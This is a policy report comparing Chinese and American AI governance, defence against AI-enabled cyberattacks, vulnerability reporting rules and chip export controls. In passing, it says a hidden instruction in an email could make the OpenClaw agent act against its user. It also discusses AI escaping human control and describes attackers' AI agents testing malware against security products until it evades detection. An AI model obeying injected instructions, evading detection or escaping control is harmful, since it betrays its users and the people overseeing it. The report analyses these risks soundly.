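|---|---|---|---|
| Audience for warnings | Chinese officials and developers | Mainly foreign governments | Both |
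| Binding rules | Tests for dangerous abilities, including in unreleased models | Tests of political content | Mostly content, in services open to the public |
| State testing | Regular tests for loss of control | Many statements and few tests | Some tests, with gaps that an official admits |
| Calls to slow development | Some interest in limits | Rejection | Mostly rejection |

The best evidence for the first reading is the audience TC260 chose. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting where China could have presented it to the world. They conclude that the framework was mainly a plan for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released Framework 3.0 at the same annual event, and that version includes guidance for developers that would be of little use as propaganda.

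The framework also has a diplomatic use. TC260 publishes it with a full English translation. Version 3.0 promotes the world AI cooperation body that China opened in July, and lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. In November the market regulator announced that China and several other countries had written a guideline on the risks of generative AI. According to Xinhua, the regulator claimed this was the first proposal of its kind for an international standard.

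Rivalry between Chinese agencies may also play a part. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. This would explain why the updates are regular, but not why the warnings have become more specific.

The record of enforcement favours the second reading. China Briefing attributes the stricter enforcement of 2026 to labelling and sector rules, which do not concern loss of control. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, expressed similar priorities in an essay on 13 September. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that his main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, followed by cyber threats, and that he did not mention human extinction. Chen also warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's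 GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, but fear of American models does not necessarily mean that the government fears its own.

Beijing has also shown little interest in slowing AI development. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that it has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slower pace as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority".

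The concern may still be sincere. American developers also warn of catastrophe while they build stronger models, and competition pushes companies in both countries to keep building. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he delayed his company's training, other firms would build equally capable models anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as having "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". A government that believed it was behind could reason the same way.

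The two readings also overlap. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escapes human control also escapes the control of the Party, which wants authority over every powerful institution. Party leaders could fear that outcome and still invoke safety to justify censoring chatbots and to criticise American export controls.

On balance, the concern seems real among China's technical advisers, and it has appeared in the Party's leading journal. It is not yet strong enough to have led to burdensome requirements for developers. The planned law could change that by requiring tests for dangerous abilities. A law that mainly gave the existing filing system a firmer basis would fit the second interpretation much better.

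## Defending networks against AI-enabled attacks

How well hospitals, banks and ministries are protected from AI-enabled attacks depends mostly on how quickly they repair their systems. Rules for AI developers do little to protect them. In 2026, AI found software flaws much faster than owners could fix them. Outside its own agencies, the US government has mainly offered companies voluntary help. China already required companies to report flaws and attacks, and in January 2026 it raised the fines for poor security.

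### More flaws than owners can fix

When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, they report it to the company or open-source volunteers who maintain it. The maintainers write a patch, which every organisation that runs the software then has to install. Attackers can exploit the flaw at any point before that. Once the patch is public, they can also study it to work out what it repairs.

The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before, so about twice as many flaws are now under attack, and defenders can't be sure in advance which ones will be.

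Software makers are fixing flaws faster too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to the site Krebs on Security. Smaller projects have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. In a critical review of the ledger, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November, the firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher, since the ledger could lag behind the repairs and some reports were recent, but most of the backlog is probably real.

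Many organisations are also slow to install available patches. CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days. These figures come from Verizon's annual data breach study, which CISA officials cited in a blog post covered in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Attackers can now use AI to write an attack within minutes of a flaw's discovery, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

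Hurried patching can break the systems it is meant to protect. After a string of technology outages in November, the director of national intelligence attributed one at the NSA to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack had caused any of the outages.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

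The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as CyberScoop reported. By autumn, national agencies were describing attacks already under way.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre found that they used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and it judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

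Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though the number of reports can't show how many.

In *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), GAO, the office that investigates for Congress, describes two cases of attackers using AI. In the first, from February, someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The attack worked on devices with weak passwords and no second login step. In the second, from June, attackers had set up a laboratory where AI agents looked for new techniques in security research, tested malicious code against different security products and reported which versions escaped detection.

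Releasing patches faster would not have helped against the February attack, which did not rely on a new flaw. In June, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly concluded that basic security has to improve across society, including software quality and response speed (summarised in Galvin, 2026).

Defenders may have little time to secure their networks. According to the CSIS think-tank report *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with comparable hacking ability or will have them in just under a year.

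### Section 2 of Executive Order 14409

The order that set up voluntary pre-release access also gave federal bodies a list of defensive tasks. The Federal Register text sets a 30-day deadline for most of them, which passed on 2 July, and a 60-day deadline for hiring.

| Task in section 2 | Responsible body | Deadline | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Not publicly confirmed |
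| Prioritise the defence of military systems | Defense Department | 2 July | Not publicly confirmed |
| Issue binding directives to civilian agencies | CISA | 2 July | Met on 10 June |
| Help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools, including strong models | CISA | 2 July | No specific programme known |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July | Launched on 14 July |
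| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July | Not publicly confirmed |
| Expand the hiring of security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Not publicly confirmed |

The military tasks are hard to check even in principle, because the order requires only "appropriate and expeditious action", which almost any step would satisfy.

CISA's task had a more concrete result. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after Trump signed the order. It has federal agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

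- Does it affect a system that anyone on the internet can reach?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give control of the system?
- Is there evidence that attackers are already using the flaw?

If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Flaws that meet fewer criteria can wait longer. When CISA examined one large agency, only 1% of its flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, because attackers exploit few flaws. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, still doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline, and he expects such deadlines to come up often.

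Agencies had 60 days to change their procedures and have until 7 December to start meeting the repair times, so there is no record of compliance yet. The directive binds only federal agencies, but it indirectly affects some private companies because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for government use, has made matching rules mandatory from the same date.

The order is weakest in its provisions for operators outside the government, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It directs CISA to "facilitate access" to security tools for them, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but it adds no money, and its measures depend on funds that Congress has already approved. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley, reviews the new federal, state and private schemes and mentions no federal programme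 that supplies models to these operators. California announced its own programme in August to help defend state systems and critical infrastructure.

Access to an AI model might not help a rural hospital much. The hospital buys most of its software and can't rewrite it, so finding more flaws helps only if the maker releases a patch and someone at the hospital has time to install it.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

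The Treasury runs its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, jointly with CISA and the Defense Department. The law firm Steptoe dates the launch to 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. According to CPO Magazine, an administration spokesperson told reporters that agencies had begun work on it in June. Officials could therefore argue that they had "formed" it in time.

A security company that uses an AI model to find a flaw in the control software of water plants, for example, can report it through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle's software sorts the reports, removes duplicates and helps check that the flaws are real. Analysts at the institute can then work with the maker of the flawed software on a repair, and the clearinghouse tells agencies and infrastructure operators which patches are most urgent. K&L Gates (2026), another law firm,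 stresses that reporting is voluntary. The clearinghouse also cannot order a company to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

When the Gold Eagle clearinghouse launched, the White House (2026) said it had already begun collecting and ranking flaws from across industries, but gave no figures. In August, CISA and the Treasury released the software that screens the reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Without a count of flaws received, patches issued or systems repaired, there is little basis for saying that the clearinghouse has made any network safer.

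Most of the specialists Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month after the launch were doubtful. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already tasked with warning people about flaws. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have set up their own coordination schemes. Others objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the choice, but security researchers have spent decades building trust with the analysts at Carnegie Mellon and already work with CISA.

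Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, thinks a good clearinghouse could turn a mass of AI-generated reports into something defenders can use. But she worries that reports could wait for weeks or months because the institute can't afford enough analysts. She also points out that a store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target, since an attacker who broke into it would not need to search a thousand separate projects.

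Even Gold Eagle's supporters expect most researchers to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the government can help most later, by telling operators about a flaw and what they can do about it. Unlike most volunteer maintainers, the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

Companies also need legal protection to share threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from lawsuits over sharing it and from some antitrust claims. The Record describes Gold Eagle as relying on that act. The act was due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protection to 2035 through the annual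 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the scheme's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share. Short-term renewals of the legal protection are a poor way to earn that trust.

### China's duties for network operators

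China's main network security measures are compulsory, and most predate the current wave of AI hacking. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires all network operators to protect their networks, with stricter duties for critical infrastructure such as power and finance. The legislature's Standing Committee amended the law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026.

The amended law mentions AI for the first time. A new article promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power. It also calls for ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks, and encourages the use of AI in network defence. It places no specific duty on AI developers.

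The larger change is in the penalties. An operator that neglects its security duties can now be fined even after a first warning. If the neglect causes a serious data leak or disables part of a critical system, the maximum fine is 2 million yuan. If it causes a critical system to lose its main function, the maximum is 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and each responsible manager can be fined up to 1 million yuan. The previous maximum for a critical infrastructure operator was 1 million yuan.

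The CAC set deadlines for reporting attacks in separate measures, issued in September 2025 and effective that November. The measures cover serious incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss above 5 million yuan. A power company, for example, has at most one hour after discovering such an incident to tell its regulator and the police. In the most serious cases, the regulator then has half an hour to alert the CAC and the police ministry. Central government bodies have two hours to report, and ordinary companies have four. The operator must submit a full account of the causes, damage and lessons within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

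A report filed within an hour of an attack will often lack detail and sometimes be wrong, because hardly anyone understands an attack that soon. Writing it also takes time from the people trying to stop the attack. But when one AI-driven campaign hits many targets in a day, a regulator could use even thin reports from the first targets to warn later ones in time.

The United States has no equivalent rule in force that covers private companies generally. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency had delayed that rule until at least May 2026.

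### The duty to report new flaws

Since September 2021, companies that make or supply network products in China have had to report any security flaw in those products to MIIT, the industry ministry, within two days of learning of it. The rule, issued jointly by MIIT, the CAC and the police ministry, also requires companies to repair the flaw promptly and tell customers how to protect themselves. MIIT passes the reports to the police ministry's cyber warning centre and to CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team.

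Researchers outside the company are encouraged but not required to report flaws to MIIT. They may not normally publish a flaw before a patch exists, and they may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in American software could therefore report it to the American company but could not lawfully report it to Gold Eagle.

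MIIT showed how seriously it took the new system in its 2021 response to Alibaba's cloud division. An engineer there had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging tool used in programs worldwide, and followed standard professional practice by reporting it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. Chinese media and Reuters reported that December that MIIT had suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well.

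### Foreign security software and AI agents in state offices

In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. The authorities feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. They did not publish the instruction, and Reuters could not establish how many companies had received it. The instruction fits a longer campaign to replace foreign software. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal described Document 79, a confidential directive from 2022 that required state-owned companies to do so in their computer systems by 2027.

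The ban has a real security rationale, because security software has access to almost everything on a network, and a hostile government that controlled the supplier would be well placed to spy. The US Commerce Department gave the same reason when it prohibited sales of Russia's Kaspersky antivirus software in 2024. But such restrictions also deprive defenders in each country of tools and information from the other. A month after its report on the ban, Reuters reported that Palo Alto Networks had chosen not to publicly link a large spying campaign to China because it feared retaliation against itself or its customers.

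Beijing has been wary of AI agents for similar reasons. OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that can read a user's files and email and operate programs on the user's computer, spread quickly in China early in 2026. In March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning staff not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing copies for security checks and possible removal. An agent with those permissions could leak documents by mistake, and a hidden instruction in an email could make it act against the user's interests.

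### Who learns first and who must act

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears of a new flaw first | Whoever the finder chooses, usually the maker | Usually the maker, with the ministry informed within two days |
| Who must repair it | Federal agencies, on CISA's deadlines | Makers and network operators |
| What finders outside the company may do | Mostly publish or share as they wish | Wait for a patch and keep details from most foreigners |
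| Private companies' reports of serious attacks | Voluntary in general, with some sector rules | Compulsory within one to four hours |
| Main sanction | Loss of government business for cloud suppliers | Fines, and suspension from state programmes |

The Chinese system gives officials more complete information sooner. It also makes someone outside the government legally responsible for the repair, which no American rule does for most software. A water company can ignore a Gold Eagle alert without breaking federal law.

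Forcing makers to act doesn't give them more programmers, however. The large number of flaws found by AI puts the same strain on Chinese makers and on the officials who read their reports, and a duty to report every flaw within two days could make the dangerous ones harder to spot. CISA's four questions deal with that problem much better. The American approach also makes it easier to keep researchers working with defenders, since they can report a flaw directly to whoever can fix it and publish if the maker does nothing.

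### Flaws collected for defence and used for attack

The United States and China both have agencies that break into other people's computers, and unpatched flaws give those agencies a way in. When either government collects flaws to repair them, these agencies have a reason to want the repairs delayed.

China says its 2021 rules are meant to get flaws reported and fixed in an orderly way and to prevent security risks, and its Foreign Ministry regularly says that China opposes all forms of hacking. Microsoft reported in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that hackers based in China had used more previously unknown flaws in the rules' first year, and thought the reporting duty was a likely cause. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how reports can travel from MIIT through CNCERT to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign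 espionage. This is good evidence that China's spies can see the reports, but it does not show that any particular flaw went from MIIT's platform into an attack. The increase Microsoft reported could also have happened because Chinese hackers became better at finding flaws for other reasons.

Microsoft has since acted on its suspicion. In July 2025 it blamed Chinese state groups for attacks on its SharePoint software that had begun before the patches were ready. Bloomberg reported the next month that the company had stopped giving early samples of attack code to security firms in countries that require them to report software flaws to the government. This also cut off Chinese defenders who had nothing to do with the attacks.

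The American government admits that it keeps some security flaws secret. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw the government has found or withhold it for intelligence or military use. The process's charter, which the White House published in 2017, favours disclosure in most cases. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws through this process in the 2023 fiscal year but did not publish how many it kept secret.

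Its best-known failure came before the charter. The NSA had used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool in 2017. North Korean hackers then used the tool in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England, and Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on staff at China's national time centre.

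The same conflict arises at Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse. The Treasury had to consult the NSA when setting it up, the Defense Department helps run it, and the NSA has reportedly been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the equities process or forbid the NSA to use flaws that companies submit. The 2015 information-sharing act gives some protection, because agencies may use what companies share under it only for cybersecurity and a few other listed purposes, such as preventing serious physical harm. The act, including this limit, expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

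AI may weaken the case for governments keeping software flaws secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 unpublished flaws and the attack code written for them. They estimated that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of such flaws in a year, so a government could expect a flaw to stay secret for a long time. AI models that find 27-year-old flaws in OpenBSD make that much less likely. If a rival's model can find the same flaw next month, an agency that keeps it secret gains only a few weeks of spying, during which its own country's hospitals remain exposed.

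## Controls on chips and rented computing power

Developers train and run frontier models on thousands of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and since October 2022 the US government has limited China's access to them. The limits applied to buying chips but not to renting them, so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap. China discourages its companies from buying American chips and restricts exports of rare earths.

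### Performance limits, licences and listed buyers

BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, sorts chips mainly by speed. It calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under rules from 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China, and so do some slower chips with high performance for their area.

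The original 2022 limits also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but was otherwise almost as powerful as its best chip at the time. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that manufacturers could also understate connection speeds or let customers adjust them after the sale, and that developers could make up for weak chips by using more of them. BIS dropped the connection-speed test in 2023.

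Other controls depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions it considers security risks, and suppliers need a licence to send them many goods, including ordinary ones. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. American rules also cover chips made abroad with American software or equipment, including those the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia.

A licence requirement can work as a ban when officials apply a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. In case-by-case review, they instead decide each application on its merits.

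### The terms for Nvidia's H200

The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

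An application qualifies only under these conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch on US soil.
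- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the applicant lists any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could therefore send China up to 300,000.

The testing condition also brings the chips into the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that American tariffs rose at the same time for chips in the same performance range. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can collect its 25% through a tariff when the chips enter the country.

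The laboratory can confirm what a chip does but not who will later use it in China, so the US government relies on the Chinese buyer to screen users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the policy will be hard to enforce and will give China many high-end chips that it could not otherwise get.

### Why renting escaped the controls

No chip crosses a border when a customer in Beijing logs in to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

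Even companies on the Entity List could rent computing power. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the list, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data. They used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips to build a model there.

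Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the House's January bill as an attempt to close this "cloud loophole" by regulating remote access itself. The rule that BIS filed on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, takes a different approach.

### The remote access rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips according to who will use them, but it still does not treat renting out computing power as an export. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under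 a US arms embargo, such as China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

Exporters and data centres must check their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. They cannot protect themselves by not asking, because export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a project of that size would need a licence today. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. Those chips could run a finished model for users well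 enough but would be poorly suited to training one large model, because training chips must exchange data constantly.

The rule took effect on 19 November. A data centre that has already received its chips also needs a licence if it then starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold. One that was already doing so before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January.

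| Transaction | Licence needed | How officials review it |
|---|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to a data centre in China | Yes | Case by case, if the conditions are met |
| B200s to a data centre in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| H200s to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Chips to another company's data centre abroad that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes, since 19 November | Case by case |

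As the last two rows show, a Chinese company that wants its own chips in Malaysia will almost certainly be refused a licence, but BIS will decide case by case whether to grant one to a provider that wants to rent the same chips to that company. The more of those rental licences BIS grants, the less strict the rule will be.

Another loophole is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products a user sees. A company such as ByteDance runs recommender systems and also trains chatbots, and the same chips can do both. To apply the exemption correctly, a data centre operator would have to know what its customer's programs were doing.

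The rule covers exports and movements of chips abroad, so it also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would deal with those data centres more directly.

Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion.

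In the same document, BIS tightens checks on chip factories by narrowing the ways they can show that a customer's advanced design is not a restricted AI chip. The change came after CSIS reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million chip components that were ordered through other companies and ended up with Huawei.

It also formally repealed a Biden-era rule from January 2025 that would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The repeal removed an export control category for AI model weights, five months after Commerce used export law to block foreign access to two Anthropic models.

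The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually announce that others wrote their rules. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help Commerce answer its critics, who by then were mainly attacking its enforcement record.

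### Smuggling and weak enforcement

In January 2024, Reuters found from Chinese tender documents that universities under American restrictions were still buying banned Nvidia chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six A100s in May 2023, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China bought one in December 2022. The purchases were tiny, but the buyers published them, which suggests they did not expect trouble.

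People outside the smuggling trade know little about how many AI chips it brings into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China under licence.

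The most damaging case for Commerce concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Commerce and Justice departments say they began investigating it in 2024, after suspicious activity suggested that chips might have gone to restricted destinations. According to the departments' chronology, reported in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Officials then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, before the Justice Department took over with a criminal investigation.

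In a less orderly account, The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that Commerce's investigators were months into their work when it suddenly halted, according to the article's opening as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the halt to Nvidia's lawyer. Unnamed officials told the Times that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) by Public Trust Tracker, a website that follows allegations against officials.

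Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and the Justice Department requested the transfer. A criminal case can be more serious than an administrative inquiry, so the transfer alone does not show that anyone protected Nvidia. As of 1 December there were no public charges. The case has become linked to a personal scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, but the question for export policy is whether a supplier could slow an investigation into its customer.

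Megaspeed also shows why the rental gap made enforcement harder. Renting chips to Chinese customers from a data centre outside China was legal at the time, so to prove a crime, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as proof that the chips went to China or that a Chinese company really owned them. Under the new rule the rental itself can be a violation, and the contracts, payments and network records it leaves are easier to trace than shipments of servers.

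### How China has responded

The Chinese government has pressed Chinese companies to do without Nvidia's chips. On 31 July 2025 the CAC, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The market regulator separately accused Nvidia of breaking competition law after its purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

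The security argument has some basis. Some members of Congress had proposed requiring chips to report their location, which would help catch smugglers but would also give Beijing reason to worry that the chips might report other information. However, the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and the pressure on Nvidia also helped Huawei.

State-funded data centres face a stricter rule. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance that they should use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

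Beijing has been less consistent with private companies. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted, and two weeks later that the government had approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The government appears to be rationing American chips, letting its strongest developers have them where they need them and reserving other demand for Chinese suppliers.

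Those suppliers have plenty of money but struggle to make enough good chips. A state investment fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) for the semiconductor industry. Huawei links 384 of its Ascend chips into one system that outperforms a comparable Nvidia system of 72 chips, though it uses far more electricity. But SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. China also struggles to make enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of an advanced lithography machine. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

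China's strongest countermeasure is restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began to require export licences for seven of the metals, and some car factories abroad soon had to stop production for lack of magnets.

In October 2025, China added five metals to its export controls and claimed control over some goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to foreign-made chips. Officials would review case by case any use in advanced chips or in AI with potential military applications.

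Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept those from April. For the same length of time, the United States suspended a new rule that extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. That rule would have made it harder for restricted buyers to buy through subsidiaries, so China's threat had directly weakened American export controls.

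### How much computing power each country has

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China, though nobody has a complete count. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, among the large AI computing clusters it knew of, those in the United States had about 75% of the total performance and those in China about 15%. Its data covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about their clusters. China's share also leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the estimate counts clusters by location.

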